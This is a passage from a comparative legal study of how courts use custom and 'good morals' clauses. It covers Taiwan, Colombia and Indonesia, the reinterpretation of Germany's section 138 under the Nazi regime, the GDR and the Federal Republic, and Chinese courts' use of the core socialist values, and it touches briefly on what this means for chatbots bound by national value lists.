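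A tradition that passes this stricter first test is less likely to fail the second. An agreement by a man to pay a concubine's living expenses is unlikely to offend good morals. The current code does not recognise concubinage, but early precedents treated a concubine as a member of the family. The courts are stricter with lovers in general. An agreement between them is valid if made after the affair has ended, but not if made while it continues.

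Tradition can also create obligations. In a dispute over land, the Changhua District Court (臺灣彰化地方法院, 2025) repeated the Supreme Court's view that heirs jointly own a dead relative's remains, but only for purposes such as burial and worship. Heirs may not abandon the remains, because tradition requires them to honour the dead, so an heir who renounces the rest of the estate still has a share in the remains.

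The two systems inherited the same traditions and, until 1949, shared the same history. Broadly, mainland litigants can rely on a wider range of practices than litigants in Taiwan, but they face a stricter moral test. In the concubine's case, deference to custom protects a woman who might otherwise have nothing, but it does so by honouring an institution that modern family law has abandoned.

### "Christian morality" in Colombia

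Article 13 of a Colombian law of 1887 provides that, in the absence of legislation, a custom constitutes law if it is general and "conforme con la moral cristiana" (in keeping with Christian morality). Colombia's 1991 constitution protects religious freedom and ethnic and cultural diversity. After it was adopted, a citizen, Alexandre Sochandamandou, asked the Constitutional Court to strike the article down, arguing that it imposed one religion's morals on everybody. The Procurator General wanted the court to remove only the word "Christian".

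The court upheld the whole article by six votes to three, on condition that judges read "Christian morality" as "general morality" or "social morality". In *Sentencia No. C-224/94* the majority reasoned that the legislators of 1887 had merely described their own society, and that in Turkey they would have written "Islamic morality". It also reasoned that the phrase added nothing to the idea of custom, because people cannot feel bound to do what they consider wicked, so a practice that a Christian community thinks immoral could never become a custom there.

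The majority also defended custom as a source of law, saying it would be odd for a democracy to respect laws made by the people's representatives but ignore those the people make themselves. It added that a custom followed in one or two departments has little chance of becoming a national statute, and that there is no reason to impose it on the whole country. Indigenous groups could therefore rely on customs that fitted their own morality, even if most Colombians had a different one, as long as the customs did not contradict statute.

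The three dissenting judges, Cifuentes Muñoz, Martínez Caballero and Morón Díaz, thought the majority had upheld the rule only on condition that it be given a different meaning. They argued that if Christian morality means social morality, and social morality is already part of custom, then the article means only that custom is law if it is custom. They also warned that judges might now measure customs against an "ethereal" social morality, or assume that a custom has to be nationwide, although the Corte Constitucional (1993) had accepted local custom in private law just months earlier.

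The dissenters were right about the logic, but the majority's reading kept an old provision in use without making judges enforce church teaching. The court repeated that reading ten years later in *Sentencia C-1175/04* (2004), a case about film classification.

The majority's method is weak in that it required no evidence of what social morality was. The majority admitted that exact statistics were lacking, but called it incontrovertible that most Colombians were Catholic and treated their religion as a sufficient guide to their morals. This lets a judge screen a custom by asserting what people believe, even though the party relying on the custom has to prove what people do. German critics made the same complaint about the decency formula.

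### Living law in Indonesia

The French drafters wanted to keep open standards out of criminal law, but Indonesia has allowed custom into its own, with elaborate precautions. Its new Criminal Code took effect on 2 January 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Disobedience by Statute* (2026). Article 1 forbids punishment without a pre-existing law, but under Article 2 this does not affect "living law", meaning customary law (*adat*) under which an act deserves punishment even though the code does not mention it.

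Before the code took effect, Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog, pointed out that it could be read in two ways. Under one reading, judges could find and apply unwritten *adat* themselves. They would then depend largely on witnesses, and an objective witness is hard to find in a close-knit community that the alleged offence has upset. Under the other, a local government would first have to put the custom into a regional regulation. Many would never get round to it, and others might invent a custom that suited them, such as a ban on entering a plantation in which local politicians had invested. Writing a custom down also fixes it in place, so the rule can outlast the community's belief in it.

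In Indonesia, Pemerintah Republik Indonesia's *Tata Cara dan Kriteria Penetapan Hukum yang Hidup dalam Masyarakat* (2025) requires each customary offence to be set out in a regional regulation. The regulation must name the community, mark the boundaries of its territory, and state the forbidden act, the procedure and the sanction. The community must still recognise and practise the rule, which must also be consistent with human rights, the constitution, general principles of law and Pancasila, the official state philosophy.

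When a community proposes an offence, the local authorities must carry out research among its members, together with academics and civil society groups. Documents alone are not enough, because the aim is to learn what people accept now. The regulation does not clearly require the same research when local politicians make the proposal, which is the concern raised in the blog. The politicians must still involve the community at every stage, and the law minister has thirty days to check the draft. If none of the proposed offences meets the criteria, the draft goes no further.

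The penalty for an individual offender is modest, a customary obligation worth no more than a fine in the code's second category. The customary institution and the local civil service police first try to settle the case by meeting with the victim and the accused, and a criminal court takes over if the offender does not comply with the outcome. Fitrianggraeni and Putri (2026), in *Regulatory Update Criminal Law Reform*, see this as a restorative approach to punishment. It also limits the damage if the authorities have misunderstood the custom.

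### Proved customs and declared values

A custom belongs to a place or a trade, and different customs can exist side by side in one country. Someone who relies on a custom in court has to prove it, and the opponent can call witnesses to say that nobody follows it any more. The state, by contrast, declares a list of national values for the whole territory, and nobody has to show that people in Dongtai or the Amazon hold those values.

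Suppose a user asks a chatbot that has to conform to a national list of values whether a builder should pay for lines that resemble a coffin. To answer as a court would under a custom clause, the chatbot would need information about where the house is and what people there expect of builders, which the list doesn't provide. If a regulator objects to the answer, evidence of local custom will help the developer only if the rule makes custom relevant.

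Custom clauses also apply uniform national values, which narrows the contrast. Chinese judges test customs against the core socialist values, and Indonesian officials test them against Pancasila. In both countries, someone must first establish what a community does, and the judges or officials then use the national values to reject some of its customs. A national-values duty can instead start from the official list of values, without any inquiry into what people do.

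A developer can read a national list of values quickly, but field research in every community that uses a chatbot would be too expensive. A national standard can also protect people from their neighbours, as under the Indonesian regulation, where the minister can stop a customary offence that violates human rights even if everyone in the district supports it.

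## What happened to Germany's clause when the regime changed?

The first paragraph of section 138 has made immoral transactions void since 1900. In that time Germany has been an empire, a republic, a dictatorship, two rival states and one federal republic. Only East Germany replaced the provision, with its own civil code, which took effect in 1976. The provision can therefore serve as an imperfect natural experiment, in which the wording stayed the same while the political system changed. It shows quite clearly that the wording did not determine what good morals required. It is harder to tell what did, because the judges, the other statutes and the economy changed too.

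### An open standard before 1933

Under the Empire and the Weimar Republic, the courts claimed to take their standard from outside the law. *Die Anwendung der zivilrechtlichen Generalklauseln (§§ 242, 138 BGB) durch die Rechtsprechung* (Anstötz, 2023) describes commentaries of 1923 and 1930 that told judges to follow the people's prevailing moral feeling. But judges were supposed to ignore unusually lax views, which the 1930 commentary said included those of wartime and the years after it. In 1931 the jurist Paul Oertmann called such clauses a mere blank in the statute, which judges could fill with little restraint.

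Some judges wanted to go further. In *On the German History of Method in Civil Law in Five Systems*, Haferkamp describes a petition that an association of judges at the Reichsgericht sent to the government in the 1920s, when inflation had wiped out the value of debts and savings. The judges declared that good faith stood above any single statute and that the legislature could not order a result that contradicted it. The court's president and its combined civil senates refused to place themselves above the legislature, so the petition had no practical effect.

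In Haferkamp's account, German legal scholars trusted neither the code, which they thought rigid and outdated, nor judges left to themselves. They tried to free judges from the code while tying them to something else, such as "life", "justice" or the national order. The professor Justus Wilhelm Hedemann warned in 1933 against a "flight into general clauses", but he did not object later when the new regime used the same clauses to remake the law.

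### Good morals as National Socialist ideology

The National Socialists despised the Civil Code as liberal and individualistic, but they left its text largely alone apart from the books on family and inheritance. The government could not write a new legal order overnight and needed judges to adapt the old one. It also wanted to keep up an appearance of legality, according to Tauchen (2011) in *Doložky veřejného blaha a neurčité právní pojmy v nacistickém smluvním právu*. Tauchen quotes Carl Schmitt, one of the regime's leading jurists, who wrote in 1934 that judges should relate good faith and good morals only to the interests of the whole, and no longer to individualistic bourgeois society. Schmitt wrote that all law would then change without the amendment of a single statute.

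According to official theory, law came from the spirit of the people and was united with morality. The older commentaries had told judges something similar about popular feeling, but Hitler now claimed the final say on what "healthy popular sentiment" required. The theory held that his will and the people's could not conflict because leader and followers were of the same kind. In 1936 Hans Frank, who led the regime's lawyers' organisation, told a congress of jurists to ask themselves before each decision how the Führer would decide in their place.

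The 1939 edition of a leading commentary named after the judges of the Reichsgericht openly stated that popular sentiment founded on the National Socialist world view was now decisive under the code. It described section 138 as an especially suitable basis for enforcing that sentiment. Judges had previously been able to choose whose thinking was fair and just under the decency formula, but the regime had now made that choice for them.

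The Reichsgericht had taken a similar position three years earlier. In a decision of 13 March 1936, it declared that under the contemporary view of the state and the economy, any selfishness that harmed the whole had to be fought by every available means, in civil as well as criminal law. Anstötz cites the decision as an example of courts correcting inherited law by the new standard.

Lower courts had begun much sooner. In July 1933 a man named Günther adopted a man named Manasse, a baptised Protestant who had fought at the front. They told the local court that they wanted Manasse to have a German-sounding name. On 25 September the regional court in Berlin held the adoption contract void under section 138. It reasoned that the two men were abusing adoption law to conceal Manasse's "non-Aryan" descent, and that this contradicted both the new state's aim of racial separation and the people's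 moral feeling. Anstötz regards the supposed abuse as a pretext, because the court merely asserted it.

A Jewish merchant in Hamburg bought a coffee mail-order business and its name, and the seller promised not to compete with him. When the buyer obtained an injunction to enforce the promise, the seller argued that the contracts were void. In November 1935 the appeal court agreed, which freed the seller from his promise. The court admitted that no statute yet dealt with Jews who traded under an obviously "Aryan" name. But it thought that many customers would go elsewhere if they knew a Jew owned the business, so an agreement that hid this from them was immoral.

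Other decisions invoked the principle that the common good comes before self-interest. In 1934 a court in Gera upheld an electricity supplier's standard terms, which required customers to tolerate power lines on their land without payment. The court appealed to customers' duty towards their fellow citizens, but also held that good faith required the supplier to build only what was really necessary and to have due regard for the landowner's interests. A court in a democracy could have reached much the same result.

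The Reichsgericht went further in 1935, in a case about a widow's pension. Her late husband's employer had agreed on a lower pension with her in 1932 and now wanted to cut it again. The court allowed a further reduction under the good faith clause. It said that "purified" views of good faith could demand a greater sacrifice from people who had been paid very well, particularly if this helped to rebuild the German economy.

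### Rüthers and "unlimited interpretation"

The legal scholar Bernd Rüthers gave the best-known account of this period in *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* ("Unlimited Interpretation", 1968). *Die Rolle der Generalklauseln in den Zivilentscheidungen des Obersten Gerichts der DDR* (Knauf, 2004) summarises his argument. Judges regularly use accepted methods to adapt old rules to new economic and social conditions, and they can use much the same methods to adapt a whole code to radically different political values. General clauses are especially convenient for this because they refer judges to values outside the code. If a new regime supplies those values, a judge can apply them and still appear to be applying the statute.

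Rüthers thought that lawyers could slow this down by paying attention to their methods. If judges have to explain each step from text to result, others can see where they have replaced the law with a political aim. But German lawyers before 1933 had been intensely preoccupied with method, and many scholars then used their skill to justify the new order. Attention to method may help judges who want to resist, but it does not give them a reason to.

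Anstötz concludes, much as Rüthers does, that the courts cared little for consistent method and used general clauses mainly to present predetermined political results as applications of the code. The Hamburg court, for example, based its result on ideology alone. It ignored a provision of the Commercial Code against misleading business names, which another court had used the year before to stop Jewish owners from calling their new firm "German". On the other court's reading, the provision would have forbidden the merchant to keep the name, and the Hamburg judges could then have considered whether the agreement was void for breaking a statutory prohibition.

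This example is also a reason not to give the clauses too much importance. If the judges could have reached the same result through the Commercial Code, section 138 was not essential. In August 1935 a court in Königsberg went further without using any general clause. It refused to let a Jewish man and a German woman begin the formalities for marriage, three weeks before the Nuremberg laws banned such marriages. The court did not examine the Civil Code's list of impediments to marriage, and said the code covered only marriages compatible with the racial order.

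By then, most legal writers agreed that judges should not apply a statute from before 1933 if it clearly contradicted National Socialist ideology and they could not interpret the contradiction away. Judges who could set statutes aside in this way had little need for open clauses, so the clauses are better described as a convenient instrument of the change than as its cause. They made the change easier and less conspicuous, and courts could use them before the legislature had acted.

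Anstötz chose decisions from courts at different levels to illustrate the influence of ideology, so they cannot show what proportion of all judgments ideology affected. Knauf cites the legal historian Rainer Schröder's warning that conclusions about the courts drawn from National Socialist legal theory have been only partly right.

Some courts resisted the new arguments. In 1882 a Bavarian municipality had agreed to supplement the local priest's salary, and after 1933 it claimed that the National Socialist revolution had released it from the contract. The Bavarian administrative court rejected this claim in a 1936 judgment that Tauchen quotes. The court called fidelity to contracts a high moral value from which no legal system could depart, and allowed exceptions for changed circumstances only in very rare cases. The regime could hardly object to this moral language, since its own theorists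 constantly praised loyalty.

### East Germany's class morality

The German Democratic Republic (GDR), founded in 1949, kept the old Civil Code for its first 26 years. Its lawyers explained how a socialist state could apply a capitalist code by arguing that the old provisions kept their form but automatically received new content when the new state adopted them, and that judges had to recognise this content. A textbook of the time attributed "class character" to section 138.

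An East German court applied this idea around 1951 in a dispute over toys. A dealer had sold them to a buyer in the Soviet sector of Berlin. Both intended the toys for resale in West Berlin, but the resale failed for lack of demand. The court quoted the decency formula and said that nobody could determine in the abstract what fair and just thinkers believed, because their views were bound to class and changed with the class content of the state. In the GDR, the court reasoned, the standard was the opinion of the mass of working people, which a judge could learn above all from the will of their state. It held the contract void because uncontrolled trade endangered the economic plan.

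Hilde Benjamin, vice-president of the Supreme Court, did not dispute the result but objected to the reasoning. She said that the new state had given new content to section 138 itself, not to the Reichsgericht's interpretation of it, and that progressive judges should discover that content for themselves without first reinterpreting an old formula. The toy judgment and the theory that Hitler's will expressed popular sentiment came from opposed ideologies, but in both, the state speaks for the people whose morality is supposed to be the test, so nobody can appeal to that morality against the state.

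The Supreme Court's own leading case concerned parts for a device that removed stuck cartridge cases from machine guns. The manufacturer had supplied them during the war and later sued its customer. On 8 November 1950, in a judgment printed in Neue Justiz (1951), the official law journal, the court held that contracts to supply a war of aggression always offended good morals. It relied on international law, including the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany had renounced war as an instrument of policy. The court applied the legal view that now prevailed in the GDR, regardless of whether the law had regarded such contracts as immoral at the time or whether the parties had doubts about them.

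The court used the same technique as the Hamburg court and applied the new morality retroactively, although many people who would reject the Hamburg decision would sympathise with this one. The idea was older than the GDR. *Kriegslieferungsverträge und § 138 BGB* (Prothmann, 1948) discusses a November 1947 judgment in which a Berlin local court held such contracts immoral. Prothmann opposed the idea, but Ernst Melsheimer defended it in the same journal.

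The Supreme Court extended the rule to wine stored for the army and to potatoes for the troops. It was more generous when a claim involved public property. After the state expropriated two firms whose workers had helped build air-raid shelters, the new holder of the firms' assets sued for the workers' wages. The court held this agreement void too, but let the claimant recover the money as unjust enrichment, reasoning that it was not the legal successor of the guilty firms.

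The court also used section 138 to promote social policy. In a 1952 decision reported in Neue Justiz (1953), it struck down a divorce settlement in which the husband had agreed to give his wife an income without work. The judges reasoned that she would have no incentive to take a job and would therefore lack the basis for the social equality with men that the constitution promised.

In 1953 a father in the GDR accepted in court that he owed more maintenance for his child in West Germany, where the cost of living had risen. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside and dismissed the claim. It blamed the higher prices on West German rearmament and concluded that a larger payment would indirectly help finance it. It therefore held that the father's acceptance was contrary to good morals and to the constitution.

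### How often did East German judges use the clause?

These decisions seem to confirm that a new regime will read its own values into an inherited clause. A lecture script from Universität Trier notes that GDR jurists reinterpreted inherited statutes much as jurists of the National Socialist period had done. Haferkamp disagrees with the stronger claim that the abuse of section 138 is a recurring problem of totalitarian legal systems. He argues that the GDR controlled judges directly and had little need for legal method, so judges could give political reasons openly.

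Knauf tested this view on 989 civil decisions of the Supreme Court from 1950 to 1958, three quarters of them unpublished. The sample includes all the surviving appeals and every second case in which the court reviewed a final judgment at the request of the state. The judges referred to section 138 in only 27 decisions (2.7 per cent) and to the good faith clause in 29. Section 138 appeared more often in the published judgments than in the unpublished ones (4.1 against 2.3 per cent), but the arguments were the same in both.

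Knauf concludes that general clauses were not central to the court's efforts to adapt the code. Apart from a few political topics, the judges used them mainly in everyday disputes. They refused to use the good faith clause to excuse owners of bombed buildings from paying mortgage interest, even though an appeal to fairness might have seemed natural. The judges were restrained partly because GDR lawyers blamed general clauses for the corruption of the law under Hitler. In their standard textbook, Hans Kleine wrote that it had been only a small step "from the general clause to the Führer's command".

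Most civil disputes raise no question of morality under any government, so 2.7 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for West Germany or for the years before 1945. Section 138 was a minor tool in the GDR, but its use was often political when it did decide a case. By Knauf's figures, it was decisive in 14 of the 27 decisions. Of these 14, five concerned war supplies, four the maintenance of children in West Germany, and one the settlement for the divorced wife.

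### The Federal Republic's new source of values

West Germany kept section 138 too, and in its Lüth decision of 1958 the Constitutional Court made the Basic Law a source of the clause's content. Haferkamp traces the idea to a debate about equal pay for women. In 1951 the labour lawyer Alfred Hueck argued that constitutional rights should bind private employers only indirectly, through provisions such as sections 138 and 826. Most of the private-law scholars who discussed the proposal that year agreed. The jurists of the 1930s had also used these clauses to bring political values into private law, but the values now came from a written constitution that protected individuals.

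The change took time, and the Bundesgerichtshof was still strict in its 1968 decision on an unmarried man's will. Some legal thinking also carried over from before 1945. Haferkamp links the post-war fashion for giving judges guiding principles beyond the code to the Academy for German Law, where scholars had drafted a National Socialist "People's Code".

### Statutes, judges and the last word

For the regime's largest aims, legislation mattered more than section 138. The Nuremberg laws of 1935 and the decree of November 1938 that excluded Jews from economic life applied to everyone at once, whereas a court could void only the contract in front of it. Judges also had no right to reject a statute passed after 1933, and this occasionally helped a victim. In 1940 the Reich Labour Court held that the 1938 decree did not allow an employer to reduce or withhold the pension of a Jewish employee who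 had retired before the decree took effect. The court allowed for a few exceptions based on popular sentiment, but Rüthers showed that these increasingly became the rule.

The judges who voided Manasse's adoption must have qualified before Hitler came to power, since he had been in office for less than eight months. A regime can evidently get such decisions from judges it did not train, but the Nazis could not rely on them completely. By 1941 jurists at the Academy were openly discussing a "crisis of confidence" in the judiciary, and in October 1942 the justice minister sent judges a letter telling them not to lean slavishly on the "crutches" of the statute. The letter suggests that the open clauses had not been enough to secure obedience.

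East Germany controlled its courts much more tightly. It dismissed most of the judges who were implicated in National Socialism and trained new ones, at first in six-month courses. Parliament elected the members of the Supreme Court, which from 1952 could issue binding guidelines to lower courts. The state prosecutor, but not the parties, had up to a year to ask it to review a final judgment. In Knauf's sample, these reviews made up only about half of the cases but produced 21 of the 27 decisions that mention section 138. The father's maintenance case was one of them, which is how a payment he had accepted became a political matter.

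The systems differed most in who had the final say on what the clause meant. Before 1933 it was the Reichsgericht. Hitler then claimed that authority for himself, and judges and commentators largely accepted the claim. In the GDR the Supreme Court held it, subject to the ruling party's changing policy, and in the Federal Republic the Constitutional Court has the last word on what the Basic Law requires of the clause. Each of these authorities could give "good morals" a new meaning without amending section 138. An amendment would have left a date and an earlier text to compare with the new one, but someone who looked up section 138 in 1932, 1939 and 1952 would have found the same sentence each time.

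## How do courts in China and Russia use values declared by the state?

Courts in China and Russia work with lists of values that the political leadership drew up, whereas in West Germany a constitution that protects individuals became a source of good morals. The Chinese Communist Party introduced the twelve core socialist values at its 2012 congress, and President Vladimir Putin listed Russia's traditional values in a 2022 decree. Both countries' AI rules cite these lists, so the courts' experience with them is especially relevant. The Chinese record is large and well studied, but there is little evidence from Russia, where the leading decisions on morality in contracts are older than the decree.

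### Article 153 and the 2023 interpretation

China had a morality clause before 2017, when legislators first wrote *gongxu liangsu* (public order and good morals) into a national statute. The General Principles of Civil Law of 1986 required civil activities to respect social ethics and not harm the public interest. The Contract Law of 1999 voided any contract that harmed "social and public interests". The Civil Code uses *gongxu liangsu* in eight articles.

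The most important of these is article 153, whose second paragraph is the morality clause. The first paragraph voids a contract, will or other juristic act that violates a mandatory provision of a statute or an administrative regulation, unless violating that provision does not make the act void. A court needs the second paragraph only when no statute or administrative regulation already settles the matter. For example, it can void an agreement to conceal a crime without discussing morality, because the criminal law already forbids that.

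Article 1 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) lists "carrying forward the core socialist values" among the law's purposes. The Supreme People's Court connected these values to the morality clause in a binding interpretation of contract law that took effect on 5 December 2023, according to *Supreme People's Court Interpretation on General Provisions of the Contract Part*, a briefing by the law firm CMS.

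Article 17 of the interpretation divides offending contracts into three categories. Some affect the state's political, economic or military security. Others disrupt public order by affecting social stability or fair competition, or by harming the public interest. The rest depart from social morality or family ethics, or damage personal dignity.

A judge who applies article 17 must take the core socialist values as a guide. The judge must also weigh the parties' motives and the purpose of the deal, how strictly the authorities regulate the matter, how often the party has made similar deals within a certain period, and the social consequences. The judgment must give full reasons. A court should not void a deal made to meet a genuine need of daily life unless it seriously affects public order, threatens national security or offends good morals.

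These factors are more definite than the German decency formula because a litigant can bring evidence about them, such as how many similar deals the other side has made. However, if strict regulation counts towards a finding that a contract offends public order, the government can influence the outcome of private disputes by regulating more strictly.

Chinese courts have also developed case groups. The usual ones for good morals are disruption of family relationships, violation of sexual morality, infringement of personal dignity, gambling and profiteering. The dignity cases include loans secured by explicit photographs of the borrower. Courts treat these loans as void because the pictures are not property and the arrangement degrades the borrower. A German court could easily reach the same result under section 138.

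### Policy that is not yet statute

Courts also use the second paragraph of article 153 in a way that is less familiar in Europe. Many ministry rules rank too low to void a contract under the first paragraph. If such a rule protects public order, a court can instead use the second paragraph to void a contract that breaks it.

In Guiding Case 170, for example, a hotel operator leased a building that both parties knew the authorities considered dangerous, and agreed to reinforce it before use. A large part of the building collapsed during the work. The operator sued for the return of its 2.2 million yuan deposit and for 2.81 million in losses, and the landlord counterclaimed for more than 24 million. A housing ministry rule prohibited leasing buildings that failed mandatory safety standards. The Supreme People's Court held that the rule protected public safety, so a lease that violated it was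 contrary to public order. The court declared the lease void, ordered the landlord to return the deposit and rejected the other claims.

Few people would object to this result, and a court could have justified it without the ministry's rule. The case matters because lower courts are expected to follow it. *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, quotes a former judge who calls guiding cases "de facto binding".

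In conference minutes from 2019, the court told judges that a contract that breaches a ministry's rule is normally still valid, unless the rule concerns public order, such as financial security, market order or national macroeconomic policy. Judges must consider what the rule regulates and how strictly, the need for secure transactions, and the social effects. As a result, an agreement to hold shares secretly for somebody else is generally valid in a private limited company, but void in a financial leasing company if it lets an individual evade the rule that only legal persons may be shareholders.

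In 2021 the People's Bank of China, the Supreme People's Court and other state bodies issued a notice on trading in Bitcoin and other virtual currencies. It warned that investments that violated public order and good morals would be void and that investors would bear their own losses. Because the notice was neither a statute nor an administrative regulation, the courts used the morality clause to give it effect in private law. They have also held that contracts for "mining" (the energy-intensive computation that creates new coins) violate public order, partly because mining hinders energy conservation and China's carbon-neutrality goals.

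This lets the state respond quickly to a new technology. But anyone who signs a contract to mine virtual currency has to know the government's industrial and climate policies as well as the statutes. An investor would also struggle to argue that virtual currency does not harm public order, because the country's highest court signed the notice.

### Two wills

China's best-known case on good morals concerns a married man's will in favour of another woman, a kind of will that German and French judges argued over for decades. The man, who lived in Luzhou, in Sichuan province, had been married for about thirty years and had an adopted son. He began a relationship with the other woman in 1994, and from 1996 they lived together and ran a business. He became seriously ill in early 2001, and his wife cared for him in hospital. In a will dated 18 April, he left essentially all his personal property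 to the other woman. After he died, she sued his widow for it. The court accepted that the will met the formal requirements but held it void because its content violated good morals.

Sixth Tone's *Moral Arbiters* (2021) reports that some 1,500 people packed the courtroom and cheered the result. However, a courtroom crowd is a poor sample of public opinion.

Chinese inheritance law left the Luzhou court more room than a German court would have had. A Chinese widow normally owns half of what the couple acquired during the marriage, which her husband cannot leave to anyone. The other half is part of his estate. Chinese law reserves a portion of the estate only for heirs who can neither work nor support themselves, whereas a German widow can claim a compulsory share whatever her circumstances. One can see the narrower Chinese rule as leaving a gap that the court filled, or as the legislature's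 decision to let people leave their own property as they wish.

Chinese lawyers disagreed along similar lines. The legal scholar Fan Yu argued in 2002 that the case had exposed a loophole, and that appealing to morality let judges follow the legislators' intentions. Fan thought such flexibility suited a society changing faster than its statutes. Many judges and lawyers wanted courts to keep closer to the written law. According to Sixth Tone, they remembered the Cultural Revolution and worried about political interference and about giving judges too much discretion.

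The second ruling is harder to defend as protecting a loyal wife. In 2001 a man in Shenzhen hired a domestic helper. He had already separated from his wife, and he claimed that she had become addicted to gambling and had had an affair. He and the helper began a relationship in 2010. Between 2015 and 2017 he sought a divorce and twice changed his will to leave the helper his real estate and company shares, but he died before the divorce was final. In January 2021 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court overturned an earlier ruling and held the will void. The couple were still legally married, and the court ruled that he could not disinherit his wife in favour of the helper.

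The public was less enthusiastic this time. Supporters of the ruling feared a different one would encourage affairs, while critics said the court had kept the man in an unhappy marriage even after his death. Like the Bundesgerichtshof in 1968, the judges gave the legal status of the marriage more weight than how the couple lived.

Neither court needed an official list of values to reach its decision. The Luzhou ruling came eleven years before the party introduced the core socialist values. These rulings are therefore evidence of how Chinese judges use an open morality clause, but not of what the list adds to it.

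### The core socialist values in judgments

The list has three groups of four values. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are for the country; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship are for the individual. In 2016 the party called for these values to be integrated into the law, including everyday judicial work. Detailed guidance for lower courts followed in January 2021.

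This guiding opinion is not a binding interpretation, and judges cannot cite it as a legal basis for a decision. Under the opinion, judges should use the values more in cases that attract wide public concern, involve vulnerable groups or raise new issues. They should start with the applicable law and the legislators' intentions, and use the values to supplement their reasoning. If no rule directly covers a civil case, they should be guided by the values and rely on custom and the most similar legal provision. If there is no similar provision either, they should turn to the spirit and purpose of legislation. The opinion also encourages courts to hold competitions for the best judgments that cite the values.

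Supreme People's Court Monitor describes a student's sample of cases that illustrates three ways judges use the values. Some use them to explain a legal standard, such as the strict test for recognising a soldier as a martyr. Others use them to allocate liability. In one case, a man injured in an accident stayed in hospital for 110 days, although his doctor had advised him to leave after 15. The court said he had wasted public medical resources in violation of the values, and made the defendant pay for only 15 days. Other judges use the values to lecture the parties. One told two business partners who had insulted each other in court to reflect on their behaviour.

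The values can also help a court create a new duty. *Integrating the "Socialist Core Values" into Legal Judgments* (Liu, 2023) examines the case of Jiang Ge, a Chinese student in Tokyo. In 2016 Jiang's roommate, who was being threatened by a former boyfriend, asked Jiang to walk home with her but did not tell her how serious the threats were. The man was waiting for them. The roommate got inside and locked the door, and he stabbed Jiang to death outside. Jiang's mother sued the roommate in China and won.

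The court praised Jiang for helping a fellow citizen and condemned the roommate for her ingratitude and hurtful messages to Jiang's mother. But none of the statutory provisions it cited mentioned a rescued person's duty to the rescuer. The court relied on a duty to keep others safe, which normally applies to people such as business managers and event organisers. An article in the official *Legal Daily* conceded a "minor difference" between this reasoning and the precise legal standard, but still called the conclusion persuasive.

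Nobody knows exactly how often judges cite the values, because the available counts measure different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and Wu | Online civil judgments with at least one of 18 moral keywords, 2001–2018 | 490,030, about 2% |
| Supreme People's Court | Civil cases "applying" the values, 2017 | 131,637 |
| Supreme People's Court | Civil cases "applying" the values, 2021 | 314,365 |
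| Liu | Online judgments containing "Socialist Core Values", 2020 | 765 |
| Liu | Online judgments containing "Socialist Core Values", 2021 | 11,514 |

The official figure for 2021 is about 27 times Liu's. In *The Dual Tales of Moralizing Courts*, Gao and Wu (2025) point out that the court did not explain how it identified its cases. They also warn against using their own data to estimate how often judges moralise, because courts do not publish every judgment and the keywords miss some moral language. Liu's figures suggest a sharp rise after the 2021 guidance, but they depend on the same incomplete database.

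There is better evidence on who moralises. Gao and Wu found the keywords in the judgments of 135,720 judges and lay assessors across China, most of whom had used any given keyword only once or twice, so the practice is not confined to a few enthusiasts. Their data end in 2018, which shows that it began before the 2021 guidance.

In many of these judgments, the moral passage makes no difference to the result. A son in Shanghai sued his father for injuries from a fight, and the court rejected the claim because the son had started the quarrel. It still told the son at length to practise filial piety, but gave the father no advice. The stakes are higher in other cases, such as one in which a Shenzhen court refused a divorce after telling the couple that people must pray for a thousand years to earn the blessing of sharing a bed.

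Gao and Wu think that judges moralise partly to carry out party policy and partly to win public trust. The Peng Yu case of 2007 gave courts good reason to want that trust. A court in Nanjing held that a man who had helped an elderly woman after she fell was liable for her fall, reasoning that he would not have helped in the way he did unless he felt guilty. Many people concluded that helping a stranger was dangerous. It later emerged that he had in fact collided with her, but by then the judgment had become a symbol of moral decline.

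The official model cases also show that the Supreme People's Court decides which of the twelve values receive attention, and can add others by treating them as part of the same moral tradition. The court published 39 such cases between 2016 and 2022. Many concerned honesty, and none was presented as a case about democracy, freedom or the rule of law. Each batch included one or two cases about filial piety, which is not among the twelve values. A further batch at the end of 2025 included cases about workplace sexual harassment and an employer who withdrew an accepted job offer.

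### Flexibility and its price

Cheng defends the flexibility of the Chinese clause much as the French drafters defended open standards, and adds that new legislation in China can take years. In the meantime, courts can deal with virtual currency, and they can change their approach to surrogacy if public morals change. Chinese judges are supposed to consider both the legal basis and the social effects of a ruling, so that the public can feel justice has been done.

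Cheng nevertheless argues that judges should use the clause only to deter intolerable conduct, not to promote admirable qualities such as selflessness. They should rely on a broad public consensus rather than their own morals, and apply a more specific rule if there is one. Cheng criticises Guiding Case 140, in which someone died after falling from a tree while picking fruit in a village's public area. The court rejected the family's claim because the village committee had taken reasonable care, but added that picking the fruit violated public order and good morals. Cheng considers the addition superfluous because the court had already decided the case under the ordinary rules on negligence.

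Liu argues that the core socialist values destabilise the law. If officials define the values as the spirit of the law, a judge who stretches a statute to fit them can always claim to have found its true meaning. Liu compares two model cases from the same batch. In one, a grandmother had given her flat to her grandchild, and the court inferred from their life together that she could stay. In the other, an adult son claimed a right to stay in his parents' flat because he lived with them, but the court let the parents remove him.

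Both rulings favour the older generation, though a lawyer could distinguish the cases because the grandmother had given her flat away and the son had never owned his parents' home. Someone relying only on the law on shared homes might have predicted one of the results wrongly, but might have got both right if they knew that courts were promoting filial piety. The values can therefore make outcomes more predictable, but only for people who know which value the courts will favour.

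Liu also suggests that instability suits the party, which wants the authority of law without its constraints. This claim is harder to establish, because muddled case law does not prove that anyone intended it to be muddled, and Liu acknowledges that courts had not yet decided highly sensitive political cases in this way. Liu and Liebman (2025), in *Redefining Law in China*, describe the values as part of a wider effort to bring the party's morality and internal rules into the definition of law. That makes the political purpose more plausible, though it does not show what individual judges intend.

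The values can also protect unpopular people. In 2019 a Beijing court cited respect and equal rights in ruling that an online retailer had discriminated against a transgender employee by dismissing her. A higher Beijing court later chose a ruling in favour of a dismissed transgender worker as a model of how to apply the core socialist values. Liu warns against reading much into this, because Chinese law still gives sexual and gender minorities little protection. A plaintiff who wins through an official value also has no independent right to rely on if officials reinterpret that value.

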